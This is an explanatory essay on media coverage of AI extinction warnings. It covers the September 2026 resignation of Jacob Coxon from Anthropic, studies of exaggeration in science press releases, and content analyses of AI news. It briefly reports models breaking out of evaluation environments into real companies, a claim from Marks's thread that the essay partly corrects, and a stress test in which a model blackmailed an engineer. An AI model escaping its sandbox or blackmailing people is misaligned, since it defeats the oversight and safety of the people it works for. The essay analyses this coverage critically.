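On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In his first post, which the Turkish news site Harici reproduced, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI would automatically improve its own capabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) correctly explained that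 such an AI is still hypothetical.

The rest of the thread was more detailed than the slogan. Coxon wrote that people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt they had to get there first because no rival would be as responsible. Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported this distinction, although it dated the announcement to Monday. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* clarified that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake.

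Coxon's most quoted sentence said that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill us all by the end of the decade. Some headlines left out who held this belief. South First's *‘AI could kill us all by the end of the decade’* (2026) used only the second half of the sentence in its headline and added that a researcher had resigned, which turned a report about what AI developers believe into a prediction by one of them. The Indian site gave the full sentence in the summary beneath.

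The difference matters because Coxon would have to explain how AI could kill everyone by 2030 to support that claim, but would need only evidence about developers to show that they believe it. His former colleagues soon provided some. Nolan also cited a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The survey supports the claim that AI could kill everyone, but not the 2030 date, because the figure was not a forecast for the next few years.

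Other outlets were restrained. The version of the Associated Press report that PBS ran, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), described Coxon as "echoing concerns" others had raised inside and outside the industry. Geoff Bennett told PBS News Hour viewers that, in Coxon's view, the industry understood the potential risks but was moving ahead anyway.

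Several reporters were puzzled that the thread had become news, since researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this one spread when so many others had not, and his Fortune colleague Forlini (2026) began her article with "Another day, another doomsday AI post". By then Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, which reflects how feeds promote posts more than the quality of his argument. Forlini complained that Coxon left the public anxious and unsure what to do. In the Irish Times, Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, made a similar complaint about the media, whose coverage he found "uncomfortably short on answers".

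### Who said 10%

The figure came from Evan Hubinger, not from Coxon, whose quoted posts contain no probability. Hubinger was still working at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. Replying to Coxon on X, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport quoted the post and considered it more shocking than the resignation.

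Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, also backed Coxon, speaking for himself, not the company. He gave no figure in the posts that reporters quoted.

| Speaker | Position in September 2026 | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Had just left Anthropic | None | "by the end of the decade" |
| Hubinger | Head of alignment science at Anthropic | More than 10% | "within the next decade" |
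| Marks | Head of a research team at Anthropic | None | "in the next few years" |
| David Muir, ABC anchor | Citing "a former AI researcher" | More than 10% | "in a decade" |

"The end of the decade" and "the next decade" sound alike, but Coxon's period runs to about 2030 and Hubinger's to September 2036. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1% a year, or between 4% and 5% by the end of 2030. A retelling that attached Hubinger's 10% to "this decade" would report more than twice that risk. Hubinger gave no yearly breakdown and probably does not think the danger is constant, so these numbers only illustrate how large the mistake could be.

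Hubinger's estimate had other limits that a short retelling can lose. He said it was personal. It was also a lower bound, so "10%" slightly understates it, and it was a judgment, with no calculation that others could check. Nolan observed that it was close to another result of the 2022 survey, a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome through loss of control over AI. But Hubinger's 10% covers ten years and the survey's figure has no such deadline, so if both are taken literally, Hubinger was considerably more worried than the survey's respondents.

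Nolan also cut short a quotation from Marks. She quoted him as writing that developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction", but left out the bracketed words that followed in his post, as Newport reproduced it, "or similarly bad outcomes". The omission makes a fear of several possible outcomes look like a fear of extinction alone. It is minor, and Nolan was otherwise careful, noting that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity.

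Newport made a much larger change when he headlined his own article "Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people". Hubinger had stated what he feared might happen, whereas a threat states what someone intends to do. There is a serious moral argument that a company building something its staff think might kill everyone is doing something as bad as making a threat, because it imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. But Hubinger did not threaten anyone, and the headline would have misinformed readers who learned of his estimate through it.

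Insiders can leave out conditions too. Marks wrote in his thread that models from several developers had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments" and into real companies, although no one had asked them to. This is misleading for Anthropic's own incidents, because those models had nothing to hack their way out of and had been instructed to attack targets, though nobody meant the targets to be real. A reporter who quoted Marks accurately would have repeated the mistake.

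### Television and the president

By the following Monday, coverage had shifted from researchers to their bosses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown in AI development. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

On September 14 Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with "Doomsday warning!" and told viewers that the country's leading AI developers wanted a slowdown and saw humanity as at risk. The quotation comes from a hostile source, *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026), a Fox News column republished by the Maryland radio station WFMD. Guthrie's claims were close to the truth, though she delivered them in the tone of a film trailer. The developers had called for a slowdown, and people at the top of their safety teams had spoken of extinction. But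 her opening blurs the difference between wanting a slowdown and accepting Hubinger's number, since an executive could support a slowdown without accepting it.

ABC's *World News Tonight* made a clearer mistake the next evening. David Muir referred to a warning "from a former AI researcher" of a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in a decade. The number and the period were right, but the estimate came from Hubinger, who was in charge of Anthropic's work on preventing this outcome. The former researcher was Coxon.

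This error probably made the warning easier to dismiss, because viewers may suspect a former employee of holding a grudge or wanting attention. Those motives would less easily explain why a company's current head of alignment science would say that his employer has no plan. Muir's mistake shows that alarming coverage can weaken a source's claim even while repeating its most frightening number.

Muir was talking that evening about President Trump, who had dismissed the extinction fears as a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a president with a high IQ. Calling the fears a hoax implies that people said what they knew to be false, and nothing suggests that Hubinger or Marks did, though they may be badly wrong about the risk. Two weeks later Trump met the heads of the leading technology companies at the White House, where they signed what he called a "constitution" for policing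 themselves. He described it as "morally binding".

### Panic or marketing

Critics made two different complaints about the September coverage. Fox News complained that broadcasters would rather frighten viewers than inform them, and that they offered "Forecasts, not facts". The distinction between forecasts and facts is sound, and ABC's mistake about the source gives the complaint some support. But when senior people at a company forecast a chance of catastrophe from the technology they are building, it is a newsworthy fact that they said so.

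The technology writer Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, argued instead that the industry had manipulated the press. In his view, doomsday talk makes the companies' software sound more powerful than it is and helps build support for laws that protect them from competition. He says it also distances executives from the results of their choices and draws attention away from existing harms, such as pollution and damage to workers. He thinks news organisations go along with it because it brings clicks without requiring them to confront anyone powerful.

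There are some grounds for suspicion. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. Warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound capable of almost anything. The companies also kept building, and on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. People who believe a technology could kill everyone might be expected to stop making it, but Coxon and Marks attribute the continued work to each company's fear that less careful competitors would carry on.

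Coxon's case fits the marketing theory poorly. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), and said that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. Bode writes that Coxon spoke up only after making "a small fortune". Both accounts can be true, since he could have made that money at OpenAI, where he worked before his roughly four months at Anthropic, but money from Anthropic's share sale can't explain what he said. He also urged other researchers to demand different conditions, which a company preparing to go public is unlikely to want.

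Hubinger and Marks presumably stand to gain if Anthropic prospers, but their warnings were an odd way to promote it. Hubinger said publicly that the company had no plan for controlling the AI it was trying to build. Marks said that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only methods to "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Investors may find powerful AI attractive, but Hubinger and Marks were describing a lack of control over it.

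The concern also predates the share sales. The AI Impacts survey is from 2022. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called a race towards self-improving AI risky and said he favoured binding rules to hold every company to a more measured pace.

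Bode lists ways the industry benefits from fear. That is evidence of a motive, but a warning can be both profitable and sincere. Showing that the companies planned the September coverage would require internal messages or testimony. A partial check is possible when a company sells shares, because it must then describe its risks to investors and is legally liable for what it tells them. If executives talked about extinction on television but left it out of the prospectus, the marketing theory would look much more plausible.

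Bode's claim that Coxon and others offered "zero evidence" is partly right. They published no study showing that extinction is likely, and a few break-ins during cybersecurity exercises don't show that either. But Coxon's supporters also made the narrower claim that developers cannot yet reliably control what their models do, and the break-ins are evidence for that. Bode calls the coverage a "work of fiction", although he acknowledges that the hacks prompted the resignation.

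Bode's own retelling is also inaccurate. He attributes to Coxon the belief that software has become sentient, is already improving itself and is thinking about killing every human being. In the posts that Harici, SiliconANGLE and Nolan quote, Coxon wrote about systems that companies were racing to build and that would "soon" be superhuman, and he did not mention consciousness. Bode makes a stronger point when he asks what the extinction story displaced, because each report about 2036 takes time that an editor could have given to the harms AI is causing now. A handful of broadcasts and columns cannot show whether editors neglected those harms in September.

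## Studies comparing papers, press releases and news stories

Critics usually pick out a story because something in it went wrong, so cases like the blackmail headlines show how distortion can happen, but not how often it does or how much of it starts with the scientists. To measure that, researchers collect a large set of papers, the press releases that announced them and the news stories that followed, then grade how strongly each document makes the same claim. If the claim is stronger in the release than in the paper, the press office or the scientists strengthened it. If it is stronger in the story than in the release, the journalist or an editor did. Most of this research covers health news.

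### Where health claims grow

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the journal article behind each release and 668 news stories about the research. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice more direct than the journal article's, causal claims drawn from correlations, and claims about humans drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations.

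The researchers graded causal claims on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks low, "might increase cancer risk" higher, and "increases cancer risk" at the top. A second person regraded about a quarter of the documents and agreed with the original grades 91% of the time.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News that had it when the release did not | News that had it when the release did |
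|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 17% | 58% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 18% | 81% |
| Humans from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 10% | 86% |

Sumner and colleagues also give these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For causal claims, the odds of exaggerated news were 0.81 / 0.19, or about 4.3, when the release exaggerated, and 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22, when it did not. The odds ratio is therefore about 20. But exaggerated news was only 4.5 times as likely when the release exaggerated (81% versus 18%), so a reporter who wrote that an exaggerated release makes it "20 times more likely" would be overstating the result.

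Most of the exaggerated stories followed exaggerated releases. The sample contained 92 stories about correlational studies whose releases had overstated causation and 169 about correlational studies whose releases had not. At the rates in the table, about 75 of the 92 and 30 of the 169 were exaggerated, so journalists added the exaggeration in roughly three out of ten exaggerated stories. Sumner and colleagues hold scientists mainly responsible for the rest, because universities seldom issue a release without the scientists' approval.

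This evidence is itself a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. Some findings may be easy to overstate, so that a press officer and a journalist would both exaggerate them even if neither had read the other's work.

In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015. The result for causal claims was almost identical, with 82% of stories exaggerating when the release did and 16% when it did not. For claims about humans, the figures were 72% and 9%. The study did not find the same association for advice, which was exaggerated in 49% of stories after an exaggerated release and 60% after a faithful one. Bratton and colleagues suspect their definition of exaggerated advice explains this. If a study linked chocolate to a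 lower risk of disease and a journalist sensibly added that readers should not eat too much of it, the graders had to count that as exaggeration.

The share of press releases that exaggerated by presenting non-human research as if it applied to people fell from 36% to 21% between the two studies. Most of the universities had signed an agreement in 2014 to mention animal research in their press releases, and Bratton and colleagues think this explains the fall. They infer this from the timing, but it is a rare sign that a simple reporting rule can work.

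Other studies have found a broadly similar link between releases and news in different samples. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined releases from scientific journals, and a separate Dutch team examined 129 university releases and 185 news articles.

Results differ on whether exaggerated press releases get more coverage. In the Dutch sample, exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely as others to reach the news. The two UK university studies found no significant advantage, but they were too small to rule one out. In 2011, 57% of releases with overstated causal claims got coverage, compared with 50% of the others. The margin of error for that difference ran from a 9-point disadvantage to a 22-point advantage.

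### The paper as a yardstick

These studies check each press release and news story against the paper, so they count a story as accurate if it faithfully repeats an exaggerated claim in the paper. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* cites an analysis of the 50 health studies most shared online, in which reviewers judged that 34% of the papers and 48% of the media articles overstated the evidence for a causal link.

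The method also doesn't cover research that journalists ignore. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, found that mainstream outlets covered 3.3% of 20.9 million papers published from 2012 to 2019. The 50 highest-ranked universities produced about 21% of the papers and received about 43% of the coverage. Someone who read only stories that were faithful to the papers could still get a lopsided picture of science.

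### Measuring certainty with software

Sumner's team needed three to four hours to grade each paper with its release and stories. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, automated part of this kind of grading. They asked trained readers to rate about 1,500 scientific findings on a six-point scale for how certain each sounded, then trained a language model to predict the ratings.

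Counting hedging words such as "may" or "possibly" measures certainty poorly, although it would have been simpler. The number of hedges had a correlation of only 0.55 with the readers' ratings. A sentence can be plainly uncertain without containing a hedging word, for example if it states that researchers still need to establish whether a relationship is causal.

Pei and Jurgens compared 6,586 findings that appeared both in a paper's abstract and in a news story. On average, the journalists expressed less certainty than the scientists had. Yang and colleagues similarly report that mainstream outlets tend to frame research cautiously. Both results are evidence against the assumption that reporters always exaggerate the research they cover.

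A later, much larger comparison in the thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) explains some of the conflict. It uses 1.1 million pairs of findings taken from all parts of the papers, not only the abstracts. Journalists again toned down findings from abstracts, but they overstated findings from limitations sections. The thesis suggests this difference may also arise because scientists write more cautiously in some sections than in others.

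A journalist can make a claim sound less certain and still exaggerate it. "Wine may cause cancer" sounds less certain than "wine is associated with cancer", but it suggests a causal link that the study did not show. A journalist who replaces the second phrase with the first has made the claim less certain by Pei and Jurgens' measure and exaggerated it on Sumner's scale.

Readers may not notice such a small change. In an experiment that Bratton and colleagues describe, people did not consistently distinguish "might increase" from "is associated with". When the researchers stopped counting shifts between such phrases as exaggeration, the exaggeration rates in the 2011 data fell, but news stories were still more likely to exaggerate when the press releases did.

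The software's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings, so it is often wrong about single sentences. Averages over thousands of sentences are more reliable, provided that its errors don't differ between journalists' prose and scientists' prose.

For AI safety, the finding about limitations sections is the most worrying. The statement "the model blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs" is certain and correct, but readers also need to know that the experiment restricted the model's choices. A certainty score may not detect that a story left this out.

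### The press-office trial

To find out whether better press releases lead to better news, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial. Its "participants" were 312 press releases from nine UK press offices at journals, universities and funders. The offices sent their drafts to the researchers, who assigned each one at random to one of four groups:

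- **Wording:** they changed the headline and main claims to match the evidence, with "may" or "linked" for correlational studies and direct causal language for experiments.
- **Caveat:** they added a sentence on whether the study design could establish cause. For an observational study, it might say that the research could not show that wine had caused the extra cancers.
- **Both:** they made both changes.
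- **Control:** they replaced an unimportant word with a synonym, such as "beverage" with "drink".

The press offices were free to reject the suggestions. The researchers then graded 2,257 news items without knowing which group each had come from.

The random assignment made little difference. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news from releases assigned to the wording change and in 52% of the rest. This difference was statistically significant, but it came entirely from the group that received both the wording change and a caveat (62%). With the wording change alone, the figure was 49%, no better than the control group's 52%. The main claims in the stories matched the evidence about equally often with and without the wording change (62% and 60%). Caveats appeared in 15% of news from releases assigned to receive one and in 10% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

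One reason is that the groups produced similar releases. The press offices had become more careful on their own. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of their releases on observational studies had an explicit caveat about cause, but more than 30% of the drafts in the trial already did. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) also found that overstated causal claims became less common in releases after the 2014 study, in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*.

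The offices also rejected about four in ten of the suggested caveats. About 40% of the releases assigned to receive a caveat ended up with one, compared with 17% of the others. If one story in five repeated the caveat, this 23-point difference between releases would produce a difference of only about 5 points in the news. The researchers observed a difference of that size, but the trial was too small to distinguish it from chance.

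Adams and colleagues therefore also compared releases by their final content, regardless of the group each had been randomly assigned to. News headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories when the release's headline did and in 32% when it did not. Caveats appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and in under 1% when it did not.

This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised one, because press offices that accept caveats may differ from others in ways that also affect the news. But whatever the cause, the figure of under 1% means that journalists almost never added such a caveat themselves. Even when the release supplied one, four in five stories left it out.

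### Whether caveats put people off

The trial gives little support to the fear of losing coverage, which may lead scientists and press officers to leave caveats out. Releases assigned to the wording change reached the news as often as the rest, at 55%. Of the releases with a suggested caveat, 53% reached the news, compared with 56% of those without one, so a small loss of coverage is possible but a large one is unlikely.

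Of the releases that actually contained a caveat, 66% reached the news, compared with 52% of the others. This does not show that caveats attract reporters, because press offices may add them mainly when they already expect strong interest, as Sumner and colleagues suggested of their own data.

A controlled experiment by the psychologist Lewis Bott and his colleagues avoids that problem. They gave trainee journalists sets of press releases that differed only in how strong the causal claim was and whether there was a caveat. Bratton and colleagues report that neither difference seemed to affect which stories the trainees chose. The trainees mostly gave the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience as their reasons.

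Bott's team also tested readers. According to Adams and colleagues, caveats led readers to rate the researchers as less confident but did not reduce readers' interest.

The effect on trust is harder to judge. Pei and Jurgens cite earlier studies in which stating uncertainty affected people's trust in science. A loss of trust would be harmful if readers came to doubt a well-supported result because its authors acknowledged small uncertainties. But readers who rely less on a finding after learning that it comes from one artificial scenario have understood it better.

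### Ten minutes of AI use

The same comparison works for a single case, such as the disputed Berkeley press release of October 9, 2026, which claimed in its headline that AI use "erodes" persistence and called the research a "landmark study". *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the release, presents its results as evidence about gradual AI risk, in which many small losses of human ability add up to serious harm. The paper therefore counts as AI safety research in a broad sense.

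Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments. In the first two, one group worked on fractions with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. After 11 or 12 problems the assistant disappeared, and everyone did three more problems without help. The third experiment used reading questions. Participants could skip any question, and because wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows how people did on the last three questions.

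| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues disclose a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test by copying the assistant's answers. They excluded 41 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, including those who failed an attention check. The control group therefore probably lost more of its weakest members, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

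In the repeat, the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions before the AI appeared and used those results to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant. This experiment was the largest and fixed the flaw, so it gives only weak support to the claim about persistence in Berkeley's headline. The reading experiment did find more skipping, but in a much smaller sample. The finding that people solved fewer problems held in all three experiments.

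None of the experiments measured how long the effect lasts. Carl Bergstrom, the biologist who criticised the release, compared the design to giving some people shovels and others trowels to dig with, then taking the shovels away halfway through. People might well slow down or give up after losing a shovel, but that would not show that shovels had damaged their ability to dig. The control group had also just worked through similar problems unaided, so its advantage could come partly from practice that the AI group had missed.

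Cutts quotes Rachit Dubey, the author who blamed the press, as saying that it misrepresents the study to claim ten minutes of AI use will erode thinking, and that "we never advocate for that language". But Liu and colleagues write that their results suggest AI assistance "erodes precisely these capacities", meaning the capacities to regulate effort and persist, and their conclusion refers to "measurable erosion" after brief exposure. Someone grading the release by Sumner's method would probably find "erodes" no stronger than the paper, because the claim is already stronger in the paper's discussion than in its results.

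Dubey had also given reporters dramatic quotes. Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains* reports his warning that rapid use of AI in education could produce a generation who "will not know what they're capable of". The article did say that the study had not yet been peer reviewed.

Other accounts changed the claim in different ways. *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (Cramer, 2026), published on the website of Carnegie Mellon, the first author's university, presented a result about answers and skipped questions as one about brains. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*, published two weeks after Bergstrom's criticism, again led with the ten minutes and said AI assistance would "erode your motivation". Its first sentence was much better, explaining that people did worse on similar tasks when they lost the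 assistance.

The Decoder limited its headline to people who use AI "as an answer machine". This reflects a pattern in the repeated fractions experiment, where the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% among those who had asked for hints or explanations. The qualifier seems more careful, but it moved the claim from a randomised result to a correlational one, and The Decoder still wrote that such use "can" erode skills. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison does not necessarily show cause.

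### When the company is also the press office

Sumner, Bratton, Adams and their colleagues studied health research, and Pei and Jurgens studied science in general. None of them graded AI safety papers, so their percentages do not apply directly to AI safety news, though their method could be used there with some changes.

A university scientist usually has to satisfy a journal's reviewers before the press office announces the result. An AI company may run the experiment and write the paper itself, then publish it on its own website and announce it the same day. The paper is then also partly a public statement by the company. Someone comparing the paper, the announcement and the news coverage could use the most detailed document as the standard, but couldn't check it independently unless the company also released its prompts and transcripts.

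The scale would also need to change. The closest match in the health studies is the inference from animals to humans, since a stress test relates to ordinary use much as a mouse experiment relates to patients. A scale for stress tests could start with "a model did this in a scenario built to provoke it" and rise through "a model did this in a test" and "models can do this" to "models do this". Entrepreneur's prediction that the new model "will likely blackmail you" would rank above all four.

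Graders would also have to look for claims that become weaker, because Sumner's scale counts only those that become stronger. University press offices generally want attention, but an AI company may prefer that a bad result go unnoticed. The scale would also miss omissions, such as the failed hypothesis that OpenAI left out of its post on simulated deployment, because every sentence in a post can match the paper even if the post leaves out the worst result.

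The finding about caveats seems the most likely to apply to AI coverage. If reporters rarely add a missing caveat about cause and effect, which many of them have learned to look for, they are unlikely to add one about the design of an AI test. A company that wants the public to know about a test's conditions should therefore describe them in the announcement as well as the system card. This alone would not be enough, since most health stories dropped the caveat even when the press release included it, and software that summarises the news can remove it later. AI reporters also draw on researchers' posts on X, which no press office edits.

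Following the example of the universities' agreement on animal research, AI companies could also commit to saying, in the first sentence of any announcement about a stress test, that researchers constructed the situation.

Headlines have less room, but often enough for the main qualifier. In April 2026 Euronews published a story on Liu and colleagues' paper by Desmarais (2026), in *Using AI for basic tasks damages a person’s intellect*, whose headline continued "in just 10 minutes, study shows". "Damages" suggests a lasting injury, and "intellect" covers far more than fractions and reading questions. The article itself explains that people did worse after losing access to the AI. A headline of almost the same length could have said so:

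> People who lost AI help after 10 minutes did worse on next three problems

This version has 14 words, one fewer than the original. It keeps the loss of the AI, which the result depends on, and limits the claim to what the researchers measured. The comparison with people who never had AI would fit in the line below.

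## Content analyses of AI news

A reader can check a headline like the one from Euronews against the paper behind it. Researchers use content analysis, which can include thousands of articles, to learn whether coverage as a whole tends towards alarm.

The share of negative articles means little without a comparison. If a third of a newspaper's articles about AI are negative, its AI coverage looks more negative than a technology company's blog but less negative than the newspaper's own crime coverage.

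### AI news compared with other news

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared articles about AI with other articles from the same outlets. Piper and Pearman searched 12 English-language outlets in four regions for articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence", published between January 1, 2022 and September 9, 2024. The search returned 48,201 articles, including false matches such as stories about Air India. They asked GPT-4o for the three central topics of each article and kept the 8,924 in which AI was one of them. For comparison, they randomly selected 4,000 of the remaining articles, 1,000 from each region.

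Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then labelled each article negative, neutral or positive. They also wrote a one-sentence moral for each article, as if it were a fable, and reduced the moral to a few keywords. Piper and Pearman used the labels to estimate how likely an article in each group was to be negative, allowing for differences between the two models and between eight versions of the prompt.

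| Region | Outlets | AI articles, negative | Comparison articles, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Globe and Mail | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China | South China Morning Post, China Daily | 12.8% | 24.5% |
| Middle East | The National, Gulf News, Al Jazeera English | 14.7% | about 21% |
| India | The Times of India, Hindustan Times, The Hindu | about 14% | 14.9% |

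The paper gives only the lowest and highest figures for the regions outside North America. Its regression coefficients show which region each figure belongs to and are the source of the two approximate figures.

The four North American newspapers were more than twice as likely as the outlets elsewhere to be negative about AI, but their articles on other subjects were even more negative, so they probably report most subjects critically rather than being unusually alarmed by AI. By the same coefficients, about 42% of their AI articles were neutral and 25% were positive, so most were not negative.

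North American AI articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to have at least one cautionary keyword, such as "risk" or "accountability". When Piper and Pearman controlled for sentiment, in effect comparing articles with similar sentiment, the gap fell to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever newspaper they left out. About two-thirds of the gap is therefore associated with the region's more negative tone, and the rest may be specific to AI.

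That adjustment alone cannot separate the two explanations. Special alarm about AI would make an article both negative and cautionary, so controlling for sentiment would shrink the gap in that case too. The argument for general news habits depends on the comparison articles, but their sentiment may not have been measured properly. The sentiment questions in the paper's appendix are about how a story represents AI, and there is no separate question for articles on other subjects. If the models answered the same question about the comparison articles, the 40.8% measures how AI comes across in stories that barely mention it, which may be a poor guide to a newspaper's general tone. Piper and Pearman had people check the keywords but report no such check of the sentiment labels.

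The comparison articles also came from a search for AI, so they are not a sample of all news. Piper and Pearman did this to keep the mix of sections and industries similar. The broad list of cautionary words includes "trust", "fairness" and "security", so a positive article about a hospital that won its patients' trust could count as cautionary.

Headlines on every subject provide better evidence that news coverage is negative in general, not just about AI. In *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt used language models to label 23 million headlines from 47 outlets popular in the United States. Negative headlines became more common between 2000 and 2019, before chatbots were widely covered.

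### Promotional coverage before ChatGPT

Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, found no support for the claim that news coverage of AI was negative. They ran news from 1956 to 2018 through Google's sentiment software to test the belief, which predates ChatGPT, that the press demonises AI and frightens the public with images from the *Terminator* films.

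Other early studies suggest that the larger problem was promotion. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives (Reuters Institute, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*). Companies were also the largest group of sources. Brennen and Nielsen concluded that the coverage often amplified self-interested claims about what AI could do, with little mention of the debates over its effects.

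Health reporting was especially optimistic about AI. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* examined 90 newspaper articles, mostly British, and found that 78 presented AI as a positive development and four presented it negatively. The count does not show how well the systems worked, so some of this optimism may have been justified. But if much of it rested on thin evidence, readers came away too reassured.

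Industry also featured heavily outside Britain. *From industry hype to emerging criticism (2026)*, an analysis of nearly 7,000 articles from four Chilean newspapers between 2008 and 2023, found that industry and technology were prominent topics. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, found that 3,560 Brazilian articles from 2023 and 2024 focused mostly on workplace uses and product launches. The articles gave little space to deepfakes, even though these mattered to the country's democracy. In Nieman Lab (2024), Nielsen still described AI coverage as led by industry sources and often uncritical.

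Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, cited by Anthis and colleagues, analyzed 30 years of New York Times articles and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for its use in healthcare.

### The change after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, a little over sixfold, though the abstract gives the increase as tenfold.

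Ryazanov and colleagues used software to look for semantic frames, a linguistics term for the kinds of situation that words call up. The verb "warn", for example, calls up a situation with a speaker, a message and a listener. They picked out the frames related to danger, deception, weapons and crime. The share of articles with at least one of these frames rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Some of that rise may have come from articles discussing AI at greater length. After the launch, the average article mentioned AI 11.8 times, up from 8.8, so there were more sentences in which a danger frame could appear. Measuring danger frames as a share of all frames avoids this problem, and that share rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%. The share for the warnings frame tripled.

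A sentence can contain a danger frame without presenting AI as the danger, for example when AI helps to catch a fraudster. Two people therefore read 400 sentences that contained such frames, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular misuses of AI, such as fraud. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

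Ryazanov and colleagues describe the new tone as more alarmist, but they did not test whether the warnings were justified. They point out that chatbots had made it easier to cheat in exams and to write convincing scam emails. Newspapers would have served their readers badly by ignoring this. The vague threats are a better sign that the alarm went beyond the evidence, since readers cannot check a danger that nobody specifies.

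The mix of outlets also changed between the two periods. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles and 3.5% of those on MSN, which republishes other outlets' stories, date from before the launch. Part of the difference between the periods may therefore come from comparing outlets that already wrote about AI with outlets that had just started.

Sentences that gave AI a humanlike role, such as speaking or believing, became more numerous but fell from 3.22% to 2.33% of all sentences about AI. Such language is a common complaint about AI coverage. Counting these roles misses other humanlike language, such as calling a chatbot "she".

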